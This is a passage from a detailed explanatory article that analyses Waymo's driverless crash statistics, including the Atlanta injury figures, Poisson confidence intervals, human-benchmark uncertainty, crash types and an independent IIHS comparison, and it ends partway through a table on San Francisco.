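The human and Waymo data also come from different years. More than nine-tenths of Waymo's miles were driven after June 2024, while the human crash records in its researchers' papers are from 2022 and 2023. Some delay is unavoidable because states take months or years to publish their data. Between 2021 and 2022, the injury crash rate rose by about 5% in San Francisco and fell by about 6% in Los Angeles. US road deaths fell by an estimated 3.8% in 2024, so human driving may have become somewhat safer since the benchmark years. If the current injury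 benchmark were 10% too high, Waymo's reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

Waymo's published confidence intervals do not include this kind of uncertainty. They cover only chance variation in the number of crashes, which hardly affects the human crash rate because the benchmark covers billions of miles. Waymo illustrated this with an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. Once the human data exceeded 100 million miles, adding more barely changed the interval. More years of police records would therefore do little to make the benchmark more certain, but a local study of unreported injury crashes could help considerably.

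## What do the Atlanta figures show, and how certain are they?

Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes over 8.624 million driverless miles in Atlanta through June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 55 over the same distance at the benchmark rate. Waymo's main page lists only rates for the city, but multiplying each rate by the mileage gives the number of crashes.

| Atlanta through June 2026 | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
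|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7 | 55.5 | 87.4% |
| Airbag crashes | 0.23 | 2.77 | 2 | 23.9 | 91.6% |
| Serious-injury crashes | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.9 | 100% |

The rows overlap because a crash that injures someone and sets off an airbag counts in both. At least one Atlanta crash appears in both, so the table is based on seven or eight separate crashes.

The published reduction is 87.39%, so the 88% in Turnbull's column is slightly too high. The difference hardly matters, because one more injury crash would have changed the result by 1.8 percentage points.

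### How much could be luck?

A fleet with exactly the same underlying safety could easily have had five injury crashes over this distance, or ten. To work out how far luck could have shifted the count, Waymo uses the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible count when crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the long-run average for a given distance is μ crashes, the probability of having exactly k of them is:

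P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 14.4 crashes, the range of long-run averages that fit the seven crashes reasonably well. If the average were 14.4, Waymo's cars would have had seven or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 2.8, they would have had seven or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval is 74% to 95% below the 55.5 crashes expected for human drivers.

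For the two airbag crashes, the same method gives an interval of 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, compared with 23.9 expected, so the reduction could be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

Waymo calculates its percentage intervals with a related method that also accounts for chance in the human crash count, but the results are nearly the same.

Both results are statistically significant by a wide margin. If Waymo's cars had airbag and injury crashes at the benchmark rates, the chance of two or fewer airbag crashes would be about one in 75 million, and the chance of seven or fewer injury crashes would be well below one in a trillion.

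Even a small number of crashes can show a statistically significant difference if it is far enough from the number expected. Waymo illustrates this with a school district where 30% of students fail a test, so a class of 20 would have about six failures on average. A class with ten failures is not significantly different from the district, but a class with only one is. Atlanta's seven injury crashes are very far below the expected 55.5.

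The Poisson formula assumes that crashes are independent, which is less certain for a fleet of cars running the same software than for thousands of separate human drivers. A software fault could lead several cars to make the same mistake in the same month, so the intervals should probably be somewhat wider. They would have to be far wider before chance could explain the difference in injury crashes.

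### The zero for serious injuries

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it recorded none there. A count of zero gives 100% however short the distance driven, and at the human benchmark rate only 1.9 such crashes would be expected over the distance Waymo drove. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of recording none.

The absence of serious-injury crashes in Atlanta is still weak evidence in Waymo's favor. If its cars have 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers, as they do in the five areas combined, they would have none over this distance 91% of the time, six times as often as a fleet at the human rate. But a fleet with half the human rate would have none 39% of the time, and the Atlanta data are too sparse to distinguish between these possibilities. The 95% interval extends to 3.7 crashes, almost double the human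 figure.

Having zero crashes would be statistically significant at the level Waymo uses if the benchmark predicted about 3.7, because the chance of having none would then be 2.5%. At the benchmark rate of 0.22 crashes per million miles, that takes about 17 million miles. Waymo had driven half of that in Atlanta by the end of June, including 3.2 million miles from April through June. At that pace, it would reach 17 million early in 2027.

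A single serious-injury crash would have changed the published result from 100% to 47%. A percentage that sensitive to one crash is not much use, and Waymo would do better to give the two numbers, 0 and 1.9, as it did in its June announcement.

The better reason to expect few serious injuries in Atlanta is Waymo's record in other cities. In that announcement, Waymo (2026) quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who said that consistent results across locations support the company's conclusions. Atlanta's injury and airbag results resemble those from the other cities, where Waymo has driven far enough to measure serious injuries too. It would be surprising if Atlanta's serious-injury results were very different. But this is an inference from other cities, and Atlanta's own record adds little support for it.

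### What changed between June and September

The September update added three months of driving to the Atlanta results that Waymo had first published in June.

| Atlanta | Data through March 2026 | Data through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Million miles | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Injury crashes: Waymo / expected | 5 / 35.5 | 7 / 55.5 |
| Reduction (95% interval) | 86% (67% to 95%) | 87% (74% to 95%) |
| Airbag crashes: Waymo / expected | 1 / 16.1 | 2 / 23.9 |
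| Reduction (95% interval) | 94% (65% to nearly 100%) | 92% (70% to 99%) |
| Serious-injury crashes: Waymo / expected | 0 / 1.2 | 0 / 1.9 |
| Chance of none at the human rate | 29% | 15% |

The headline percentages barely changed between June and September, but with the additional miles, the smallest reduction compatible with the injury data rose from 67% to 74%.

The airbag reduction fell from 94% to 92% because of one crash. That is too little evidence to show a decline in safety, and the 94% was also too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

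The human benchmark also fell slightly, from 6.60 injury crashes per million miles to 6.44. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the places where its cars drive, so they probably did slightly more of their driving in parts of Atlanta with fewer crashes.

### Why Atlanta was missing before June

Waymo first included Atlanta's miles in its data files in June 2025 but left the city out of its combined results. It still omitted Atlanta in March 2026, saying the city had too few miles for statistically significant results. Three months later, it announced that Atlanta's results had reached statistical significance.

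That explanation is doubtful for injury crashes. Waymo's cars had five of them in Atlanta through March 2026. Even if all five happened before the end of 2025, the difference from human drivers would have become statistically significant after about 1.8 million miles. If Waymo had driven less than that by the end of December, it must have driven at least 3.6 million miles in Atlanta from January through March. It drove only 3.2 million in the next three months, when the service was presumably larger. The difference in injury crashes was therefore probably already significant when Waymo said it was not.

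Waymo may have been applying a stricter rule. It says it evaluates a type of crash once a power analysis, a calculation made beforehand of how much data a study needs, indicates that it could detect a difference. Waiting for enough miles is sound practice, but waiting for a favorable, significant result would be a problem. A company that did so would tend to publish each city's figures when chance had made them look better, and would publish cities with poor results late or never. Waymo's public wording mentions both limited miles and significance, so it is unclear which kind of rule it used.

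The September update partly tests whether luck made the first Atlanta results look too good, because it adds miles from April through June that the first release did not use. Waymo's cars had two more injury crashes in those months, assuming that Waymo did not reclassify any earlier ones, compared with about 20 expected at the benchmark rate. That is a reduction of roughly 90%, with a lower limit of about 65%, so there is no sign that the first results were due to luck. However, Waymo published the first release on 24 June, when it could already have known about most of the crashes in those months, so only miles driven after that date can provide an independent test.

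Nobody outside Waymo has tested the Atlanta result in a published study. The IIHS study that Turnbull cited does not include the city.

### Atlanta's high human crash rate

The human benchmark for injury crashes in Atlanta is 6.44 per million miles, more than three times Phoenix's 1.95 but slightly below San Francisco's 6.71. Waymo's 87% figure depends on the Atlanta benchmark, and a reader might reasonably ask whether driving there is really that dangerous.

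The other benchmarks suggest that much of the difference is real. Atlanta's airbag benchmark is 2.1 times Phoenix's, and whether an airbag deploys depends on the force of the impact, not on how police record the crash. Atlanta's serious-injury benchmark is 2.2 times Phoenix's. Some of the difference comes from the kind of streets involved. Waymo's Atlanta service began in a compact area that includes Downtown and Buckhead. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* made the same point about San Francisco, whose downtown has far more crashes per mile than the suburbs of Phoenix.

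That leaves a factor of about 1.5, which must come from crashes with lighter injuries. Only 3.4% of the injury crashes in the Atlanta benchmark are serious, compared with 5% to 6% in the other four areas. Waymo's tables fit two possible explanations. Police in Georgia may be more likely than police in Arizona to record a complaint of pain as an injury, or Atlanta may have more low-speed crashes that hurt people without setting off an airbag.

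If the cause is police practice, the comparison is still fairly even, because Waymo also counts a crash when someone alleges an injury. The benchmark would be misleading if Georgia's records included many alleged injuries that would not have appeared in Waymo's crash reports. That seems less likely, since a passenger or another driver who tells the police about a sore neck has good reason to tell Waymo too.

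The location adjustment is probably not the main reason for Atlanta's high rate, because the county-wide freeway rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for Atlanta and Phoenix differ by about as much. In every area, the surface-street rate was at least 1.7 times the freeway rate, so Atlanta's freeway rate of 2.4 injury crashes per million miles implies a surface-street rate of at least 4.1 across the three counties. Waymo's reduction would still be about 80% compared with that rate.

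Correcting for crashes that human drivers never report to the police also makes little difference. Without the correction, the benchmark would predict 37.8 injury crashes instead of 55.5, and the reduction would be about 81%, with an interval from 62% to 93%.

A harsher test is to assume that human drivers in Atlanta are as safe as those in Phoenix. They would then have had 16.8 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo's seven would be 58% fewer, with an interval of 14% to 83%, which still excludes zero. Luck could plausibly explain the whole difference only if the true human rate were about 1.7 crashes per million miles or lower, roughly a quarter of Waymo's estimate. An error that large is hard to believe, but one big enough to lower the reduction from 87% to 80% is quite possible.

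The high benchmark also makes it unwise to rank cities by their percentages. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger in Atlanta (87%) than in Phoenix (71%) because people crash more often in Atlanta, so it is no sign that the taxis drive better there. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta (0.81) than in Phoenix (0.56), but that difference could easily be luck. A fleet with the Phoenix rate would have had seven or more injury crashes in Atlanta about one time in five.

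### Some of the crashes

Five of the seven injury crashes can be matched to federal reports that Platform Aeronaut has copied onto its robotaxi-tracking website. One is the December 2025 collision in which a car pulled out from a side street into a taxi's path. The official source is NHTSA's crash file. Waymo wrote all of the accounts, and NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* cautions that the reports may be incomplete or unverified.

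The earliest two date from September 2025. At 2:44 one morning, a car ran a red light and hit a pickup truck, which then struck the Waymo taxi travelling beside it. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11794*, an ambulance took the taxi's passenger to a hospital with alleged minor injuries, and an airbag deployed in another vehicle. This must be the one airbag crash in the June release. In the other case, a cyclist on a shared trail rode past a stop sign and hit the left rear side of a taxi crossing the trail, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11806*. The cyclist also went to a hospital.

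The most severe of the five crashes, by Waymo's grading, happened in October 2025, when a car rear-ended a taxi that had stopped at a stop sign. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11841* lists the injury as moderate, with hospitalization. Because Waymo did not report it as serious, this crash could not have raised Atlanta's count above zero under the published rule, whatever the police recorded.

In Waymo's accounts of these crashes and the one in December, another road user failed to stop or moved into the taxi's path. An April 2026 crash is harder to judge. A bus in the left lane had stopped short of an intersection because there was no room beyond it. A Waymo taxi in the right lane passed the bus and entered the intersection, where an oncoming pickup turning left hit its side. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14701* gives the taxi's speed as 15 mph and notes that its passengers alleged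 minor injuries. The pickup's driver would normally have had to yield, but a stopped bus can hide turning traffic, and a careful driver might have slowed to a crawl before passing it. Waymo's account does not describe what the taxi's sensors could detect.

Crash reports do not include incidents without a crash. In September 2025, for example, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, which led NHTSA to open an investigation.

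At least two injury crashes have happened since the period covered by the September update. The OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Injury and Fire Incidents in Atlanta and Los Angeles* (2026) describes a rear-end collision that caused a fire and injured two people, in a summary that software generated from news coverage. The incident monitor dates the crash to July, so it should appear in the next update if the taxi was driverless.

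The more important case is from October 2026. In Waymo's account, republished by The Machine Record, a website that collects reports of robot incidents, a speeding car entered an intersection and hit an SUV. Both vehicles struck a curb and a wall, and the car then crossed the road into the lane of an approaching Waymo taxi. The taxi slowed to a stop, and the car hit its front left side. Two passengers in the speeding car alleged serious injuries and went to a hospital. The site gives the federal report number as 30270-17066, but its source link has a different number, so the case is worth checking against NHTSA's file before relying on it.

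Waymo entered the severity as serious, so whether this counts as Atlanta's first serious-injury crash will depend on the police report. It can count even though the taxi was stationary and the two passengers may have been hurt when their car hit the SUV or the wall. The human benchmark treats bystanders' cars the same way.

The crash would first count in the update covering October through December, which Waymo will probably publish in March 2027. If Waymo keeps driving 3.2 million miles a quarter in Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about 3.3 serious-injury crashes over the total distance its cars will have driven there by the end of December. One Waymo crash would be about 70% fewer, but the difference would still not be statistically significant. With one crash, Waymo would need about 25 million miles in Atlanta, rather than 17 million, to show that its cars are in fewer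 serious-injury crashes per mile there than human drivers.

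## Where does the five-city reduction come from?

Most of the reduction comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, which accounts for 59% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, but only 30% of the miles they drove. Atlanta accounts for 6% of the avoided crashes. These crash shares come from multiplying the rates on Waymo's page by the mileage in each area.

| Area | Share of miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo injury crashes | Reduction | Share of the 841 |
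|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 30% | 553 | 55 | 90% | 59% |
| Phoenix | 34% | 180 | 52 | 71% | 15% |
| Los Angeles | 25% | 167 | 58 | 65% | 13% |
| Austin | 8% | 68 | 11 | 84% | 7% |
| Atlanta | 3% | 55 | 7 | 87% | 6% |
| All areas | 100% | 1,023 | 183 | 82% | 100% |

(The area counts add up to 183, one more than the rounded overall rate suggests.)

### The weight of San Francisco

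Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between areas than the human benchmark does. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in the Bay Area. Most of the variation in the reductions therefore comes from differences in how often human drivers crash.

Outside the Bay Area, Waymo's cars had 128 injury crashes, 73% fewer than the roughly 470 that human drivers would have had. Including the Bay Area raises the reduction by nine percentage points. If the true human crash rate in the Bay Area were a third below the benchmark, the estimated number of injury crashes avoided across all five cities would fall from 841 to about 657, and the combined reduction would be 78%.

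The airbag result depends much less on San Francisco. The Bay Area accounts for 37% of the airbag crashes avoided, and leaving it out lowers the reduction only from 82% to about 80%. San Francisco's human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, but only 1.5 times as many airbag crashes. One likely reason is that people walk and cycle more in San Francisco, and a car can badly hurt a pedestrian without setting off an airbag.

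Los Angeles has the smallest reduction in injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 74%. It has a low benchmark and the highest Waymo rate of the five areas. The gap between Waymo's rates in Los Angeles and Phoenix is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but such a gap is easier to find when picking out the worst of five areas. Both areas have a 77% reduction in airbag crashes.

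The Bay Area benchmark has also fallen, from 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's data through December 2025 to 6.71 six months later. Waymo has probably been doing more of its driving there outside the densest districts. If that continues, the combined reduction could shrink even if the cars drive as well as before.

### Severity

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes (three, compared with about 58 expected) has a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99%. The whole interval is above the 82% reduction for all injury crashes, so the cars probably do reduce serious crashes by more than minor ones, as long as few police reports are missing.

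The reduction holds without San Francisco. Outside the Bay Area, Waymo had one serious-injury crash, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers. In Los Angeles it had none, compared with about 10 expected.

The three crashes were already in the data through December 2025. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove another 92 million miles in Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers would have had about 18 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Waymo recorded none, which is why the headline figure rose from 92% to 95%. This is impressive if the data are complete, but the newest crashes are the most likely to have police reports still pending.

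Airbags provide another measure of severity. In about 13 of Waymo's 80 airbag crashes, an airbag deployed in the Waymo itself. The benchmark predicts nearly 290 such crashes, so the reduction is 95%, compared with 82% for airbags in any vehicle. In most of Waymo's airbag crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle. For example, a driver who runs into the back of a taxi can set off their own front airbags without setting off the taxi's.

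### Intersections and rear-end crashes

Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types. Its chart for injury crashes shows nine of them.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
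| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

The two missing types are head-on and backing collisions. By subtraction, they account for about 16 Waymo crashes and 34 expected ones.

Intersection crashes account for 46% of the injury crashes avoided. The reductions are also large for people outside cars, but they are based on fewer crashes. The 95% intervals are roughly 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists. These intervals overlap, so the data do not show that the cars avoid any one of these groups better than another.

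Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected for human drivers. This largely follows from how crashes are counted. The human benchmark counts both the striking car and the struck car in each two-car rear-end crash. If a fleet never ran into anyone but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, it would have half as many rear-end crashes as they do. That 50% reduction is close to Waymo's 48%.

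Evidence on who hit whom supports this explanation. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports of automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and narrowed them to cars with nobody at the wheel. About four-fifths of the remaining crashes were Waymo's. The rear-end analysis was limited to crashes with an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or more than a possible injury. For every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended a driverless car, a driverless car rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times, with an interval of 5 to 23. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

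Jang took these roles from the form's entries on which part of each vehicle made contact. That was sensible, because those entries showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, and a language model reading the companies' written accounts identified only 7 of them.

If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, another driver rear-ended the taxi in nearly 80 of them. Human drivers would have been rear-ended in about 85 such crashes over the same distance. Other drivers therefore seem to rear-end Waymo's cars about as often as they rear-end each other.

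This matters for the suspicion that robotaxis get rear-ended because they brake abruptly. If that happened often enough to matter much, the number should be well above 85. Empty taxis could hide part of the effect, though, because rear-end crashes often injure people in the front car, and an empty taxi has nobody in it to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Counting airbag crashes avoids that problem. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear airbag crashes where human drivers would have had 57, and the same calculation again puts the rate of being struck close to the human one. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase.

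A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but a car about to enter an intersection can brake if it sees another car about to run the light. If Waymo's cars never caused intersection crashes but avoided no others, the reduction should again be about 50%. The 96% reduction means they also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused. Route choice may contribute, since a fleet that made fewer difficult left turns would have fewer of these crashes, and the benchmark does not adjust for turns.

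Jang found a similar pattern without using mileage figures, by comparing the mix of crash types among Waymo's cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of Waymo's crashes that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half of the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang included. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, Waymo's share was between a quarter and just under half of the human share. The method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but an error in Waymo's mileage could not produce these differences.

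In secondary crashes, as in rear-end crashes, the taxi is often hit without having caused the collision. In Atlanta in September 2025, for example, a pickup was pushed into a Waymo taxi after another car ran a red light. A 59% reduction is plausible for a car that avoids starting such chains of collisions but cannot always avoid being hit in them.

### Collisions below 1 mph

The 41% of reported collisions with a speed change below 1 mph mostly cause dents and scratches. If a car rolling at 2 mph bumps a stopped car of the same weight and the two move off together, each changes speed by 1 mph. Waymo estimates the change from its sensor data, using a model of how momentum passes between vehicles, and classifies the collision by whichever vehicle's speed changed more.

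A raw count of Waymo's federal crash reports is a poor measure of how many people its cars hurt. The 41% does not show that Waymo's collisions are less severe than human drivers', and Waymo says nobody can yet estimate a comparable figure for human drivers with much certainty.

The share was about half in Waymo's first large study and 43% in the data through December 2025. The June 2025 change in the reporting rules removed many light collisions from the newer data, so the decline is not evidence that collisions are getting more forceful.

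### Did the reductions last?

Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023; final journal version 2024) covered 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. It reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks.

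The 80% reduction was based on about four Waymo injury crashes where human drivers would have had 20. From that count alone, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The difference was statistically significant in San Francisco and in all three cities combined, but not in Phoenix alone.

Results for crashes with any damage were inconclusive, mainly because the researchers could not settle on a human crash rate for comparison. Police records adjusted for unreported crashes gave 10.5 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while a study that recorded ride-hailing drivers there with sensors gave 64.9. Almost any robotaxi would look safe against the higher rate, which is a good reason to concentrate on injuries.

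The second paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and was the first to find a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. With nearly five times the mileage, the estimate is still 96%, and the interval has narrowed to about 94% to 98%.

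None of the 11 crash types was significantly worse for Waymo in that paper. Front-to-rear injury crashes did not show a significant reduction then, but they do now, because the longer record makes smaller effects detectable.

The airbag result has been stable too. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* described Waymo's figures for Phoenix and San Francisco through December 2024. By then, Waymo's cars had been in 13 airbag crashes, 83% fewer than the 78 expected.

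So the reductions have held as the mileage grew almost fortyfold, although the 80% from 2023 and the current 82% were not calculated in quite the same way. The first paper used county-wide human rates, without the later adjustment for location. If the current reduction were calculated that way too, it would be somewhat lower, perhaps no better than in 2023.

Subtracting Waymo's figures through December 2025 from the current ones gives the figures for the first half of 2026. In the four areas other than Atlanta, its cars had 54 injury crashes over those 92 million miles, compared with about 302 expected, which is again a reduction of 82%. They had 30 airbag crashes, compared with about 135 expected. That is a reduction of 78%, down from 83% through December. Chance could easily explain the smaller reduction, but the next two or three updates will show whether the decline continues.

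### Old and new software in one total

Waymo combines all its driverless miles since September 2020, whatever software or hardware the cars were using. It says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to draw firm conclusions. It also points out that researchers pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles outnumber old ones because the fleet has grown quickly.

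These are fair reasons for publishing a combined figure, but the combined figure would be slow to reveal a bad software release. If a release had doubled the injury crash rate from April through June 2026, to about 1.4 per million miles, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%. A fault confined to one rare situation might not change the figure at all.

Pooling can also make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are now if the current software is much better than the early versions, because the old crashes still count. Few of the miles are that old, though.

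The question will matter more as the fleet changes. In July 2026 Waymo said that its sixth-generation driving system was running in the Hyundai IONIQ 5, a new vehicle for the company, with a specialist on board, so those test miles do not count as driverless. Once the specialists leave, the new cars' crashes will be added to the older cars' total, but a passenger in a new car will want to know how safe that model is.

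Waymo says it uses a separate safety process to evaluate each new configuration before release. The crash comparison is a later check on that process. Outsiders can't sort the crashes by software version when Waymo keeps the version confidential, but they can sort them by date and use earlier data files to find the mileage for each period. Waymo should publish a rolling 12-month figure next to the total, now that it has enough miles to do so.

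### The claim about 841 people

Waymo says at least 841 people avoided injury. It calculated this from the number of avoided crashes by assuming at least one injured person per crash, which it calls a conservative assumption.

That assumption is reasonable for the human crashes, because every injury crash hurts at least one person and some hurt several. The benchmark counts vehicles, but this does not inflate the total much. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles, they would nearly always have collided with someone outside that group, so nearly every vehicle in the estimate represents a separate crash. That would no longer be true if Waymo's cars became a large part of traffic.

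The 841 is a central estimate, so it doesn't support "at least". Chance variation in Waymo's own crashes alone gives a range of about 812 to 866. Errors in the benchmark could matter far more, since the figure would be about 515 without the correction for crashes not reported to the police. Nobody can check the number of people against the federal reports either.

When a Waymo car avoids a distracted driver, that driver may hit the next car instead, so avoiding a crash does not always reduce the total number of crashes.

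The estimate also assumes that people would have driven every mile that Waymo drove, including the empty ones. That is roughly right if passengers would otherwise have taken human-driven taxis, which also travel empty between fares. It is wrong if they would have driven themselves. In the extreme case, with half of Waymo's miles empty and every ride replacing a trip in the passenger's own car, human drivers would have had about 512 injury crashes, about 329 more than Waymo's 183.

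Even then, the service would have reduced injury crashes. Waymo understates its case when it says its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% before it caused a net rise in crashes. At the published rates, Waymo's cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before they were in as many injury crashes as the human drivers would have been.

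## Have researchers outside Waymo found the same?

The most thorough outside check is the IIHS study that Turnbull cited. Eric Teoh, David Kidd and Luke Riexinger released it as a preprint in July 2026 and have submitted it to a journal. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. The reinsurer Swiss Re found large reductions in insurance claims, but it did that work with Waymo.

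The IIHS study covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 through 2024. It stops before Waymo's service opened in Atlanta, so it can support the Atlanta results only indirectly.

Teoh and colleagues did their own analysis, but they used data from Waymo. They took the mileage from a paper by Kusano and colleagues and the crashes from the reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. The 50 million miles they studied are part of the 271.3 million in Waymo's figures. The study could therefore expose a flaw in Waymo's method, but not a false mileage figure or a crash that Waymo never reported.

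### From 977 incidents to 64 crashes

Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to account for crashes that human drivers never report. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi record.

They began with 977 separate incidents from all companies. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, and two more whose written accounts were too incomplete to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain generally did not if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any disagreements.

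They judged 80 of the 736 crashes police-reportable and another 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. For human drivers, the comparison uses about 900,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
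|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
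| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile, and an interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, although that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but that result falls just short of statistical significance.

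The 81% reduction in injury crashes excludes seven Waymo crashes because the federal reports listed their severity as unknown. Waymo's own method would count such a crash if the written account mentioned an injury. If all seven hurt someone, and none of the human crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would be about 72%.

The study does not show a reduction in crashes with cyclists, while Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with them. Most of the disagreement is about the human rate. Waymo's benchmark works out at 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS rate of 0.05, even though the IIHS rate includes crashes without injuries. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of that gap, and the rest may come from Waymo's heavy driving in San Francisco, where people cycle a lot. The IIHS comparison also rests on only three Waymo crashes. At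 least two of those were "maybe" cases, because the researchers marked only one cyclist crash across all companies as clearly reportable. That is too little data to confirm or contradict Waymo's 86%.

### How much depends on judgment

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Driverless Waymos were involved in 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate directly with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers would make Waymo's cars appear to crash 83% more often than people do.

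Teoh and colleagues excluded 308 of those 372 crashes as too minor for a police report. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if about 139 of those exclusions, or 45%, were wrong, which is unlikely. They also counted the doubtful cases. If they had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they considered clearly reportable, the reduction would have been 88% instead of 68%.

As a check, the researchers looked at whether the federal reports mentioned the police. 68% of the crashes they called reportable did, as did 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was conservative, because the police apparently had no part in many of the crashes they counted. But the 16% applies to a much larger group, so together the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's count by the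 same proportion would lower the reduction to about 64%. This adjustment could be too large, because police may be quicker to attend a robotaxi crash than an ordinary one.

Jang later ran a similar test, using a language model to classify the written accounts under a detailed set of rules. On a comparable set of crashes, the model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61%.

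For injury crashes, the IIHS filter was fairly favorable to the robotaxis. Across all companies, the researchers excluded 34 of the 75 crashes with a known injury, or 45%. If they had excluded only 32%, the share of human injury crashes that Waymo assumes go unreported, the 81% reduction would be about 77%.

A simpler rule, such as counting every crash that needed a tow truck, would work badly because companies send a truck for any robotaxi that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In the federal reports through August 2026, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

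Teoh and Kidd first tried reading crash accounts in 2017, in a study of Google's self-driving test cars, which had a person at the wheel. They found that the cars had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues objected that the 2017 study filtered the human crashes and the human mileage differently, for example by including crashes on state highways but not the miles driven there. The new study excludes freeways from both. It still includes trucks, buses and motorcycles in the human data, which should matter little because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

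### Why San Francisco looks worse

The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues did not publish intervals for individual cities, so the intervals below use the same Poisson method as the earlier ones for Atlanta.

| City | Waymo million miles | Waymo crashes | Reduction, all police-reportable (95% interval) | Reduction, injury crashes |
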